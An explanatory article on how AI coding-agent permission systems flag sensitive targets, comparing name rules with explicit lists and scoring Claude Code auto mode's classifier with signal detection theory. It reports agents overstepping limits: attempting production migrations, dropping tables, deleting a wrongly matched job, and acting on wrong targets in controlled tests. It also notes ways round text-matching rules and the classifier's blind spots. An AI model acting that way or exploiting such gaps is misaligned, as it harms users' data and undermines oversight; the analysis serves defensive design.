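# Name-based rules and explicit lists for marking what AI agents should treat as sensitive

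## How a permission system decides that a target is sensitive

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command shell, a file editor or a cloud provider's interface. Agents that write software often run on a developer's machine with that developer's credentials, so they can reach much of what the developer can, including production systems (the live servers and databases that customers depend on). An action's target is the thing it reaches: a host (a machine on a network), a database, a storage bucket, a branch of a code repository, a namespace (a named partition of a computing cluster) or a file. A wrong command on most targets wastes a few minutes' work, but some targets are sensitive, whatever their names, because a wrong command there destroys customer records or stops a service.

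An agent's own judgement is a weak safeguard for sensitive targets. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account by Claude's developer, Anthropic, mentions an agent that attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. It also lists honest mistakes among the causes of dangerous actions, such as when an agent assumes that a shared resource is a test resource. The software that approves an agent's actions therefore needs its own way to identify sensitive targets. It can flag a target so that stricter rules apply to it. A name rule flags any target whose name contains or resembles certain words, such as every host with "prod" in its name. An explicit list flags particular targets that someone has written down.

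### One command through auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses both name-based rules and explicit lists in auto mode, a setting that lets the agent work without routinely asking for approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes auto mode as the starting mode on several subscription plans, and since version 2.1.283 it has also been the starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, so many people use it without having chosen it. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a permission mode called Auto-review, which an outside firm tested alongside auto mode for Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

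Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to find out why payments are failing, and the agent writes `ssh payments-prod-2`, a command that opens a remote shell on the host with that name.

Claude Code first compares the command with the permission rules that users and administrators keep in settings files. Deny rules block an action, ask rules prompt the user, and allow rules let the action through. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks them in that order and stops at the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. A deny rule on `ssh *` blocks the shell on payments-prod-2 even if an allow rule names that exact command. If there is only the allow rule, the shell opens with no further check, unless the user has turned on the option that sends every shell command for review.

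These rules match the text of a command. Claude Code strips a few common wrappers first, so `timeout 30 ssh payments-prod-2` still matches a rule on `ssh *`. The rule doesn't match if the same program is called by its full path or from inside another shell. A rule that names payments-prod-2 also wouldn't match a command that reaches the same machine by its IP address. Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

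If no rule matches, Claude Code approves most read-only actions and most edits inside the working directory. A remote shell is neither, so the command goes to the permission classifier, a second model that allows or blocks actions before they run. In the design that Anthropic published in March 2026, a fast filter first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the verdict is to block, the classifier reviews the same material and reasons at length before deciding. This two-stage design still let through 17% of a small set of real overreaching actions. Unlike the fixed rules, the classifier has instructions to judge what a command would do, so it is supposed to evaluate the `ssh` call even if the agent hides it in a script and then runs the script.

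The classifier's material is narrow. It consists of the user's messages, the agent's tool calls apart from read-only lookups, and the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't argue its way past the check with a sentence like "this target is definitely agent-owned". It leaves out the output of commands because hostile instructions can arrive there, planted in a web page or a file. (On output, Anthropic limits the statement to the requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier. There is also a server-side form of review, which Anthropic mentions in its guide to error messages.)

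The agent may already have run a command whose output identifies payments-prod-2 as the live payment server, or read an inventory file that lists it as one, but the classifier receives neither the output nor the file. It receives the name in the command, whatever the user has written, and a standing description of the organisation's infrastructure. The name is often the best evidence available to it, which largely explains why there is a name rule.

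Two other documented behaviours follow from the classifier not seeing tool output. It can't use the output of a command to establish that a repository is public, though it can use a user's statement that it is. From version 2.1.205, it also blocks a recursive forced deletion if the target is a shell variable whose value came only from earlier output. The block clears when the agent writes the actual path into the command. An organisation can supply some of the missing information with a hook, a small program of its own that runs after a tool call and attaches a note for the classifier.

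Since version 2.1.195, auto mode has by default blocked interactive shells into a "sensitive remote target", along with port-forwards, which relay network traffic to the remote machine. The default rule treats payments-prod-2 as such a target because its name contains "prod". The developer can clear the block, but only with a message that describes the action directly and specifically. "Open a shell on payments-prod-2" should be enough, but "Find out why payments are failing" should not, because Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* excludes general requests. For example, asking the agent to clean up a repository doesn't authorise it to overwrite the repository's history. After a block, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

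### The three kinds of environment entry

The standing description of the infrastructure is a set of short entries, of three kinds, that users can edit. The entries are in ordinary prose, which the classifier interprets like any other instruction. Anthropic advises people to write them as if describing their systems to a new engineer.

Context entries give background, such as the organisation's name, what it uses Claude Code for, its cloud providers, how it manages secrets, and whether the agent runs on an ordinary machine or in a closed container. They don't flag anything by themselves, though the entry for protected deployment namespaces is a partial exception. Until someone fills it in, the classifier uses the default for sensitive remote targets instead.

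Trust entries list what counts as inside the organisation's boundary, such as its repositories, internal domains, storage buckets and package registry. Until a user adds entries, the boundary includes only the repository the agent is working in and that repository's configured remotes.

Sensitivity entries name what the protective rules should treat as high-risk. There are three of them, and each switches on different restrictions.

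| Sensitivity entry | What it names | What the classifier blocks without the user's explicit say-so |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Sensitive data locations and audiences | Buckets, databases or paths that hold personal, confidential or regulated data or credentials, and who may receive the data | Access to the location, copying data out of it, sending data to an excluded audience |
| Sensitive remote targets | Hosts, namespaces or containers that count as production | Interactive shells and port-forwards |
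| Protected infrastructure-as-code scopes | Resources that a team builds and changes from configuration files, with tools such as Terraform | Applying changes to the resources, or destroying them |

Trust and sensitivity are separate properties, and a target can have both. A company's main customer database may be a legitimate place for the agent to send data, but also a place where the company especially doesn't want it to delete any. Anthropic therefore limits a trust entry to permitting data flow, so it doesn't cover destructive operations or the use of credentials on the same infrastructure.

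The trust list starts almost empty and the sensitivity list starts broad, but both defaults are cautious. An empty trust list leaves unfamiliar destinations outside the boundary, so the classifier treats them as suspect. An empty sensitivity list would protect nothing, so Anthropic fills each of its three entries with a broad heuristic, and the protective rules work before a user has configured anything. For example, the heuristic that matched payments-prod-2 counts any host or namespace whose name contains `prod` or `production` as a sensitive remote target. Once a user names concrete targets, the rules apply to those instead.

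The documentation doesn't make clear how far the default extends beyond those two words. The default is a sentence that a model has to interpret, and the model might reasonably apply it to a host named `live-db` or might not. A plain text search for "prod" would at least be predictable.

### Name rules and explicit lists

Claude Code applies name rules to branches and files as well as hosts. Auto mode lets the agent push to any branch of the working repository except a side branch with a name like `production`, `release` or `gh-pages`. The classifier judges a push to one of those separately, possibly as a release to customers. If a file's name, path or type marks it as sensitive, auto mode blocks the agent from putting its contents into a commit or pull request unless the user has named both the source and the destination.

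An organisation can explicitly list its own hosts or databases in a sensitivity entry. An administrator can also list specific branches in the fixed permission rules to deny pushes to them. The fixed rules match text, but a sensitivity entry depends on the classifier to recognise that a command involves something on the list.

In practice people mix the two methods. One of the sample rules in Anthropic's guide forbids changes to files under `infra/terraform/prod/`. Somebody chose that directory, as they would for a list, but the rule also covers files created there later. The two methods differ in how they treat new hosts. If a team adds payments-prod-3, a rule that matches "prod" flags it immediately, while a list that names payments-prod-2 doesn't cover it until somebody edits the list. If the team adds ledger-7, which holds the company's accounts, the "prod" rule misses it, and only someone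 who knows what the host is for can add it to a list.

### Sensitive targets and harmful actions

A flag describes a target, but it doesn't establish whether a given action on that target would do harm. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026), a field account, shows how much the two can differ. It describes three developers on one team who had turned off approval of individual commands because the confirmations slowed them down. Their working environments also held credentials that could reach production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of their agents ran `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a database table and everything in it, on production systems.

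In both cases the table was a scratch table that the developer had recently made and meant to rebuild. A later review of agent settings, session records and database logs found that the actions matched the task and that no production data had been lost. The organisation did not treat the events as security incidents. But Salomon and colleagues point out that nothing in the controls had distinguished a scratch table from a critical one before the commands ran, so the same setup would have let the agents delete a table of customer orders.

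This is one anonymised account from a security company, which has not released the underlying records. The company presents it as an illustration and does not estimate how common such cases are. It still shows that sensitivity can depend on whether one considers a whole database or a single table inside it. The production databases were sensitive by any reasonable standard, but the scratch tables inside them were not, since an owner who lost one only had to rebuild it. On the scale Anthropic used to grade harm in real sessions, deleting rows from a production database scores 7 out of 10, and overwriting a scratch file in the local workspace scores 0. Dropping a scratch table on a production database has the location of the first case and the consequences of the second.

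Auto mode would probably have stopped both commands, though whether that counts as a success depends on what is being scored. From version 2.1.200, it blocks the deletion of a stateful resource (one that holds data) that the agent did not create in the same session, unless the user named the resource.

A method for flagging targets can produce four outcomes. Flagging a sensitive target is a hit, and leaving one unflagged is a miss. For example, a rule about "prod" would miss the sensitive target ledger-7. Flagging an ordinary target is a false alarm, which is what a literal search for "prod" produces on a demonstration server named product-demo. Leaving an ordinary target unflagged is a correct rejection.

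The same four words apply to decisions about actions, with "an action that should be blocked" in place of "a sensitive target", and a single event can be classified differently for the target and the action. In the field account, flagging the production database would have been a hit, but blocking either `DROP TABLE` would have been a false alarm, because the developer wanted the table gone and nobody stood to lose anything. Salomon and colleagues would still make production access read-only by default and require extra authorisation before any command that alters a table's structure. This would accept some false alarms about actions because the database's status may be the only information available before the command runs.

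## Scoring a flagging method: hits, false alarms and what each error costs

The four outcomes reduce to two rates. The hit rate, H, is the number of hits divided by the number of sensitive targets. The false-alarm rate, F, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of ordinary targets. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so they add no information.

Neither the hit rate (H) nor the false-alarm rate (F) means much alone, because a method can get a perfect hit rate by flagging everything or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing. Signal detection theory, which grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s, is the usual tool for interpreting the two rates together. Psychologists first applied it to perception, and an influential 1966 book by Green and Swets set out the theory for them. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw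 and Todorov, 1999) lists later uses, including medical diagnosis, lie detection, jury decisions and industrial inspection.

### Discriminability and the threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that a method reduces the evidence about each case to a single score. For a permission classifier, this might be how dangerous an action looks. Dangerous actions score higher on average, but the scores overlap, because some dangerous actions look routine and some routine ones look alarming. The method flags whatever scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold gives more hits but also more false alarms. The method can get more hits without more false alarms only if the scores overlap less.

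The standard measure of overlap is based on the assumption that the scores for each kind of case follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that both curves are equally wide. The width is given by the standard deviation, and about 68% of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its mean.

The function z(p) gives the point on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area is to the left of the mean, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% is to the left of a point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1. In Excel the function is NORM.S.INV.

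Now suppose that ordinary cases have scores centred on 0, sensitive cases have scores centred on d′, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. F is the share of the ordinary curve to the right of the threshold, which puts the threshold at −z(F). H is the share of the sensitive curve to the right of the threshold, which puts it at d′ − z(H). These are the same point, so:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

This is the discriminability, the distance between the two curves. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the threshold:

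c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A method with d′ = 0 can't distinguish the two kinds of case. A negative c means the method flags readily, and a positive c means it flags only when there is a lot of evidence.

Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives an example of why it matters to separate sensitivity (d′) from response bias (c). Two people take a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces. The first recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. The second recognises 98% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 50% of the new ones. The first gets 84% of the answers right and the second only 74%, but both have a d′ of about 2. The second person is just more willing to say "old", with a c of about −1.

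As the threshold moves with d′ fixed, H and F trace a curve called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC). A higher d′ gives a curve closer to the ideal corner, where H is 1 and F is 0.

Real data fit this model only roughly. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, collected curves from fields including medical imaging, weather forecasting and polygraph testing. Plotted as z(H) against z(F), they were close to straight lines, as expected if the distributions are normal. Equal widths would give every line a slope of 1, but most slopes ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. When the slope isn't 1, d′ changes with the threshold, so it no longer measures discriminability alone. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates can't reveal this problem.

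### Auto mode's error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for both stages of auto mode's classifier, which then ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The miss rates come from 52 dangerous actions that agents attempted in real sessions. In each case, an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The false-alarm rates come from a separate set of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees. The last two columns follow from the formulas above.

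| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | d′ | c |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 2.9 | −0.07 |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% | 3.6 | 0.85 |

For the first stage, H is 0.934 and F is 0.085. The z values are 1.51 and −1.37, so d′ is 1.51 + 1.37 = 2.88 and c is −(1.51 − 1.37)/2 = −0.07.

Radiologists arrived at a similar two-stage design decades ago. In the 1940s, they were troubled that colleagues sometimes read the same X-ray differently. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this was partly because some needed less evidence than others to call an image abnormal. Radiologists then began checking all the images with a low threshold and re-examining the suspicious ones with a high threshold. Auto mode's second stage can lift a block but never add one, so it can only remove false alarms or add misses.

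The rise in d′ from 2.9 to 3.6 suggests that the second stage also separates the cases better. If Anthropic had simply made the first stage stricter until its false-alarm rate fell to 0.4%, a constant d′ of 2.9 would imply a hit rate of only 59%, compared with the pipeline's 83%. But the 59% figure depends on the scores of dangerous and ordinary actions being equally spread out. If the scores of dangerous actions are twice as spread out (a slope of 0.5), a stricter first stage would have kept a hit rate of about 81%, which a sample of 52 actions can't distinguish from 83%. These figures are therefore weak evidence that a model does better when it reasons at length, though that is plausible.

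The small sample also leaves the miss rate itself uncertain. Nine misses out of 52 is 17%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 0.4%, this puts the pipeline's d′ anywhere from about 3.2 to 4.0. (The first stage's 6.6% isn't a whole number of actions out of 52, so it is presumably an average over repeated runs.)

The value of d′ also depends on which dangerous actions go into the test. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out, the first stage missed 1.8% and the full pipeline missed 5.7%. Combined with the same false-alarm rates, these give d′ values of about 3.5 and 4.2. The real actions were harder, partly because many depended on whether the user had consented. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to the action, so better flags on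 targets wouldn't have fixed them.

Newer figures cover hits and misses but not false alarms, so they can't be used to calculate d′. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that auto mode had blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) in a controlled study. It also reported that the miss rate on synthetic attacks by an outside firm, Apollo Research, had fallen from 12% to 7% after changes to the classifier, but warned against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

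Anthropic mainly gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public, which ought to improve discriminability. But a lower threshold would also have cut the miss rate, so the drop in misses alone doesn't show that discriminability improved. Wixted gives the example of a person who says "old" to all 25 faces from an earlier list, which is consistent with a perfect memory or with no memory at all.

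### When dangerous actions are rare

A false-alarm rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but its effect depends on the base rate of dangerous actions. Anthropic's published error rates don't include one, so take one action in 1,000 as an illustration. Of a million actions, 1,000 are dangerous and the full pipeline blocks 830 of them. It also blocks 0.4% of the 999,000 ordinary actions, or 3,996. That makes 4,826 blocks, of which 830, or about 17%, are correct. (The match with the 17% miss rate is a coincidence.)

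The first stage alone would block nearly 85,000 ordinary actions along with 934 dangerous ones, so only about 1% of its blocks would be correct. For the full pipeline, that share also depends heavily on how common dangerous actions are. With the same error rates, it rises to 68% if one action in 100 is dangerous and drops to 2% if one in 10,000 is.

The number of blocks is poor evidence that a classifier is catching harmful actions. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a block, and presents this as a sign that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block, if the errors are independent. Gusto's blocks might therefore be real catches, false alarms or a mixture.

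Blocking may be worthwhile even when most blocks are wrong, because a false alarm in auto mode usually leads to only one retry. A false alarm that interrupts a person is more disruptive.

### Where the threshold should be

The best threshold depends on the base rate and on the cost of each kind of error. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives it by comparing the expected value of saying yes with the expected value of saying no. The comparison uses a likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence would be if the case were dangerous, divided by how probable it would be if the case were ordinary. In terms of costs, the method should flag a case when this ratio is at least

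β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

where p is the base rate. With two equally wide bell curves, the best criterion is

c = ln β / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. Rare dangers raise β and expensive misses lower it. Landy's example is an airport baggage screener. Hardly any suitcase contains a bomb, which favours a high threshold, but a missed bomb could destroy a plane while a false alarm costs a few minutes, which favours a low one. (Human screeners tend not to find the best balance when targets are rare.)

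If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the first factor is 999. If a miss is only as bad as a false alarm, a block is worthwhile only if the evidence is at least 999 times as probable for a dangerous action as for an ordinary one. If a miss is 999 times as bad, β is 1 and the best criterion is neutral.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm for a given threshold to be the best one. The full pipeline has a d′ of 3.6 and a c of 0.85, which correspond to a β of about 21. At a base rate of one in 1,000, that threshold would be best if a miss were about 47 times as bad as a false alarm. Dropping a customer database is surely worse than 47 retries, so on these assumptions the pipeline is too lenient for such actions. However, if only one action in 100,000 is dangerous, the same threshold is best when a miss is about 4,700 times as bad as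 a false alarm. The calculation treats two stages as one adjustable threshold, so the exact numbers are not very reliable, but they do show that a threshold is hard to judge without knowing the base rate.

### A hypothetical inventory

The same measures apply to targets. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 targets, 50 of which are sensitive. A name rule flags 35 of the sensitive targets and 95 of the 950 ordinary ones. The company's explicit list contains 30 of the sensitive targets and 2 ordinary ones added by mistake.

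| | Name rule | Explicit list |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Sensitive targets flagged, of 50 | 35 | 30 |
| Sensitive targets missed | 15 | 20 |
| Ordinary targets flagged, of 950 | 95 | 2 |
| Hit rate | 70% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 0.2% |
| d′ | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| c | 0.38 | 1.30 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 27% | 94% |

The list has a much higher d′ but leaves five more sensitive targets unprotected than the name rule does. Overall accuracy is no better a guide. The list classifies 97.8% of the targets correctly and the name rule 89%, but a method that flagged nothing would score 95%, because 950 of the 1,000 targets are ordinary.

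The list's d′ of 3.1 is misleading because the theory assumes graded evidence and a threshold that can be lowered to catch more targets. A list has neither, since a target is either on it or not. If the company wanted to flag more targets, it could only pick them at random, because the list holds no information about targets that aren't on it. By the time it had flagged 95 ordinary targets, as many as the name rule does, it would have caught about 32 of the 50 sensitive ones. The name rule catches 35, and a true d′ of 3.1 would mean catching 48.

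Landy describes a threshold model that fits this case better, in which the evidence produces only two states, "detect" and "no-detect". Someone who simply reports the state has a single point on the ROC graph. Adding random yeses or noes extends that point into two straight lines rather than a smooth curve. The list has a single point, and so does a literal search for "prod", though its owner can add words such as "live" or "main", each of which brings in some more hits and false alarms. A classifier that scores how strongly a name suggests production comes closest to the graded evidence that d′ requires.

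d′ also behaves oddly when errors are very rare. If the company deletes the two mistaken entries, F becomes 0, z(F) is minus infinity and d′ has no usable value. A common fix, which Stanislaw and Todorov describe, replaces a rate of zero with 0.5 divided by the number of cases. With this fix, deleting the entries raises the list's d′ from 3.1 to about 3.5, although the list still protects the same 30 sensitive targets.

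### Comparing methods by cost

Expected cost is the number of misses times the cost of a miss, plus the number of false alarms times the cost of a false alarm. Calculating it requires no assumptions about bell curves or thresholds. In *"Utilizing" signal detection theory*, Lynn and Barrett (2014) make a related case for including costs and benefits in signal detection theory, so that it can model good decisions as well as analyse data.

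In the inventory, the name rule has 5 fewer misses than the list but 93 more false alarms. Its total cost is therefore lower if a miss costs more than 18.6 (93/5) times as much as a false alarm. The table gives total costs at three ratios, with the cost of one false alarm as the unit, and includes the two trivial methods for comparison.

| Cost of a miss | Flag nothing | Explicit list | Name rule | Flag everything |
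| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 5 | 250 | 102 | 170 | 950 |
| 30 | 1,500 | 602 | 545 | 950 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 2,002 | 1,595 | 950 |

The list has the lowest total cost when a miss costs 5 times as much as a false alarm, and the name rule does when a miss costs 30 times as much. Above a ratio of 57, flagging everything costs less than either method, because the 15 or 20 sensitive targets they leave unprotected outweigh the extra false alarms. In practice, the cost of a false alarm wouldn't stay constant, since people who face stricter rules on all 1,000 targets may start to ignore the rules or turn them off.

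*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) also finds that the better method depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The study tested classifiers that decide which permissions an agent should have for a given task. A classifier can grant a permission the task doesn't need, which adds risk, or withhold one the task needs, which can make the task fail. RoBERTa-large, a small language model, withheld a necessary permission in 21% of tasks, while Claude Haiku, an Anthropic model working from a few examples, did so in 11%. But when the researchers varied the settings, RoBERTa-large could match any task completion rate that Haiku reached below 84%, with less remaining risk. Only Haiku could reach higher rates, between 86% and 90%, so RoBERTa-large is the better choice unless an organisation needs that many tasks to succeed.

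That study also weighted unnecessary permissions by severity. Permission to read a database counted triple and made up 34% of the fine-tuned classifier's weighted total of unnecessary permissions.

Weights of this kind could also change the result for the inventory. Suppose a typical miss counts as much as 30 false alarms, which gives the name rule a lower (better) total than the list, 545 to 602. Suppose also that one of the sensitive targets is ledger-7, the accounts host that a "prod" rule misses, and that missing it counts as much as 300 false alarms. The name rule's total then rises to 815, while the list's total stays at 602 if the person who wrote it remembered ledger-7.

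## Flagging by name: how it works and where it errs

The name rule in the invented inventory catches 70% of the sensitive targets and flags 10% of the ordinary ones. A real rule's rates depend on how the software finds and compares names, and on how consistently people choose them.

### From a command to a flag

The software first has to find a name. In `ssh payments-prod-2`, the name is the argument after `ssh`. Other commands refer to a target through an environment variable, an alias or an identifier such as `vol-3f9c27ab`. The software may be able to look up the name behind an identifier, but that takes an extra request and separate credentials.

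*RiskHarvester* (2025) gives an idea of how often this first step fails. The tool searches source code for passwords and other secrets and works out which database each one opens, so that developers can remove the most dangerous ones first. Its recall, or hit rate (the share of real items that it finds), was 94% for database names and 90% for table names. Its precision (the share of reported items that are correct) works out to about 96% for both. For SQL Server databases, it reported no wrong names but found only 62% of the database names and 33% of the table names. If a name rule would flag 70% of sensitive targets but receives only 62% of the names, its hit rate falls to about 43%, assuming the two kinds of failure are independent.

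The software then splits the name into parts, usually at punctuation, at capital letters and between letters and digits. Both `payments-prod-2` and `paymentsProd2` become "payments", "prod" and "2". Nothing marks the word boundary in `paymentsprod`, so it stays in one piece unless the software uses a dictionary to find it.

The rule then compares the name with a listed word, such as "prod". A substring search matches "prod" anywhere in the name, so it doesn't need the splitting step. A whole-word search matches only if one of the parts equals "prod". A regular expression, a formula for text patterns, can do either, but small details change what it matches. For example, `\bprod\b` matches "prod" only with a word boundary on each side. Most software counts underscores and digits as parts of a word, so this pattern matches `db-prod-1` but not `db_prod_1` or `prod2`.

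Finally, the software either flags every match or excludes some. CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding security flaws in source code, excludes some matches when it searches for variables that may hold sensitive data. According to GitHub's *CodeQL library for JavaScript/TypeScript*, a name counts as sensitive if it matches at least one "maybe sensitive" pattern and no "not sensitive" pattern. The "not sensitive" patterns are for names that suggest the data is already hashed or encrypted.

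Exclusions can go wrong in the same way as matches. Someone who excludes names containing "test" to avoid flagging test machines also removes the flag from `orders-prod-latest`, because "latest" contains "test".

### Ten invented names

The table applies three rules to ten invented targets, the first six of which are sensitive. The substring rule flags any name that contains "prod". The whole-word rule flags names that have "prod" or "production" as a separate part. The third rule works like the whole-word rule but excludes names that also have "test" or "dev" as a part.

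| Name | What it is | Substring | Whole word | Whole word with exclusions |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| `payments-prod-2` | Live payment server | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| `prod-ab-test` | Live server that shows two versions of a site to real customers | Hit | Hit | Miss |
| `ordersprod` | Live order database | Hit | Miss | Miss |
| `heron` | Customer database with a code name | Miss | Miss | Miss |
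| `vol-3f9c27ab` | Storage volume that holds the customer database | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| `bookings-staging` | "Staging" database that live customers use | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| `product-catalog-dev` | Developer's copy of the product catalogue | False alarm | Correct rejection | Correct rejection |
| `reproducer-04` | Machine for re-creating bugs | False alarm | Correct rejection | Correct rejection |
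| `prod-mirror-test` | Disposable copy of a production database | False alarm | False alarm | Correct rejection |
| `scratch-dev-3` | Developer's scratch machine | Correct rejection | Correct rejection | Correct rejection |

From left to right, false alarms fall from three to one to none, but hits fall from three to two to one. These names are here to illustrate errors, so the proportions don't indicate real error rates. The trade-off is real, though, and works much like raising a threshold, because each refinement that stops flagging an ordinary target also misses a sensitive one whose name shares the same feature.

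A rule that flags any name containing `prod` also flags `product-catalog-dev` and `reproducer-04`, but matching whole words avoids both errors. `prod-mirror-test` is harder to classify because the machine does mirror production, and whether it is disposable depends on what somebody copied into it. If the copy contains real customer records, deleting it may be harmless, but sending its contents elsewhere is not.

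A rule that looks for "prod" would miss `heron`, `vol-3f9c27ab` and `bookings-staging`, however it compares text. The owner could add "heron" to the words the rule looks for, but that amounts to listing the database. Adding "staging" would catch `bookings-staging`, but it would also catch every real staging machine.

### Fixed patterns and instructions in prose

Auto mode's default rule is prose for a model to interpret, not a pattern. Anthropic's wording covers names that "carry" `prod` or `production`, which could mean as a substring or as a whole word. A capable model would probably see that "product" is a different word and that `ordersprod` is "orders" followed by "prod". Substring matching and whole-word matching each get only one of these right. If a context entry or the project's CLAUDE.md identifies heron as the customer database, the model can use that too.

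The drawback is that nobody can be sure in advance what the model will flag. An administrator can run a fixed pattern over an inventory of 1,000 names, read through the matches and expect the same matches tomorrow. A model might treat `prod-mirror-test` differently depending on the rest of the command, and an update to the model could change its answer. A substring rule for `prod` flags `prod-old-safe-to-delete` whatever the rest of the name says, but a model might also treat `safe-to-delete` as information about the machine, and that label may be out of date.

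A system can also combine both methods by running a broad substring search, then having a model clear obvious accidental matches such as `product-catalog-dev`. This would reduce false alarms and keep the first step predictable, but the model would never be given `heron` to check, because the search wouldn't flag it.

### When a name is good evidence

A name is evidence of a target's role only because people tend to follow a convention when they choose it. In the invented inventory, that convention makes a match seven times as likely on a sensitive target as on an ordinary one, so a match raises the probability that a target is sensitive from 5% to 27%.

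The same rule can be informative at one company and nearly useless at another, depending on how people name machines. If they are stricter about keeping "prod" out of the names of ordinary machines, and the rule flags only 19 of them instead of 95, a match raises the probability to 65%. If they routinely name test copies after the originals, and the rule flags 475 ordinary machines, a match raises it to only 7%, hardly more than before the match.

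Organisations can make names more reliable by enforcing the naming convention, for instance with a provisioning tool that blocks any new host without an environment label. The label is then always present, but someone can still choose the wrong one, and a machine's role can change after it is named.

Agents also treat names as evidence when they choose what to act on. In one case Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name on a computing cluster. Auto mode blocks this kind of action, because the job might not be the one the user meant and might belong to someone else.

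In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents behave when an instruction doesn't properly identify its target. They wrote 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release, and worded each one 32 ways while keeping the environment and the correct action the same. Some wordings named a unique target, while others referred to "the old one" or "the stale config" when several candidates fitted.

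Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent affected the wrong target or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Vagueness about the target was the main cause of wrong-target actions. Saying that the same operation was on a shared or production system barely reduced the agents' willingness to act. Most of the instructions were deliberately vague and the agents ran without approval prompts, so these rates aren't estimates for ordinary work. The results still suggest that it would be unwise to rely on the word "production" to make an agent stop by itself.

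### Name matching in source code

Security tools have searched source code for sensitive names for years, so their record gives some indication of what to expect from name rules for infrastructure. CodeQL's patterns cover passwords, certificates, account information and private data, among other things, as GitHub's *CodeQL library for Python* describes. In May 2026 one contributor, geoffw0 (2026), in *Shared*, proposed a set of corrections to these patterns. Several of the errors were of the same kinds as those in the table above:

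- A search for "card no" also matched `wildcard_no`. Similarly, "oauth", a login standard, matched inside `coauthor`, and "file" matched inside `profile`.
- An exclusion for encoded data ruled out `security_code`, because the name contains "code".
- An exclusion for encrypted data was supposed to ignore "unencrypted", but it still found "crypt" inside the word. A name that specifically marked data as unencrypted could therefore count as evidence that the data was protected.

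People who work on this problem professionally wrote these patterns, which five programming languages share, but such errors still turned up in 2026. Geoffw0 tested the new version on 100 Rust projects and 100 Python projects. It flagged a few hundred more pieces of data as sensitive in the Rust projects and nearly 500 more in the Python ones. After reading more than 40 of the Python results, geoffw0 judged most of the additions excellent and a few weak, and noted that the rule for "account" matched too widely.

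That kind of check can reveal false alarms but not the sensitive variables that both versions overlooked. *A hybrid LLM workflow can help identify user privilege related variables* (2024) has the same limitation. It compared a language-model method with a conventional one that searched variable names for privilege-related keywords and traced the flow of user input. To keep the work manageable, the researchers examined only variables that at least one method had reported, so both methods could miss a privilege variable with an uninformative name without the miss counting against either. A company that reviews its "prod" rule by reading through the flagged hosts has the same problem. To estimate the misses, it would have to check what a random sample of unflagged hosts does.

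Katz, Moshtari and colleagues (2025), in *SIExVulTS*, did label both kinds of case, classifying 2,683 variables in Java code as sensitive or not. They then trained models to make the same classification from a variable's name, its type and the surrounding code. The model they selected reached about 94% precision and 94% recall. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not trained for the task, reached 79% and 61%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, because it had to find every sensitive item in a whole file while the trained models judged one item at a time. GPT-4o is also an old model by now.

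The models classified variables best when they saw the method that contained the variable, plus any relevant lines elsewhere. They often misclassified a variable when they saw only the lines where it appeared, and they did poorly with the whole file because of the noise. Katz and colleagues argue that fixed lists of terms such as "password" and "cardNumber" miss project-specific names. This is plausible, but they didn't test such a list, so their figures don't show how much the context adds to simple name matching.

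The 94% precision would also not carry over to a company's infrastructure, because precision depends on how many of the variables are sensitive. In that dataset, 57% were. If only 5% were sensitive and a model classified 94% of each kind correctly, just 45% of its flags would be right. The labels are also uncertain, since the reviewers agreed less about variables (kappa 0.68) than about text strings (kappa 0.85). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.

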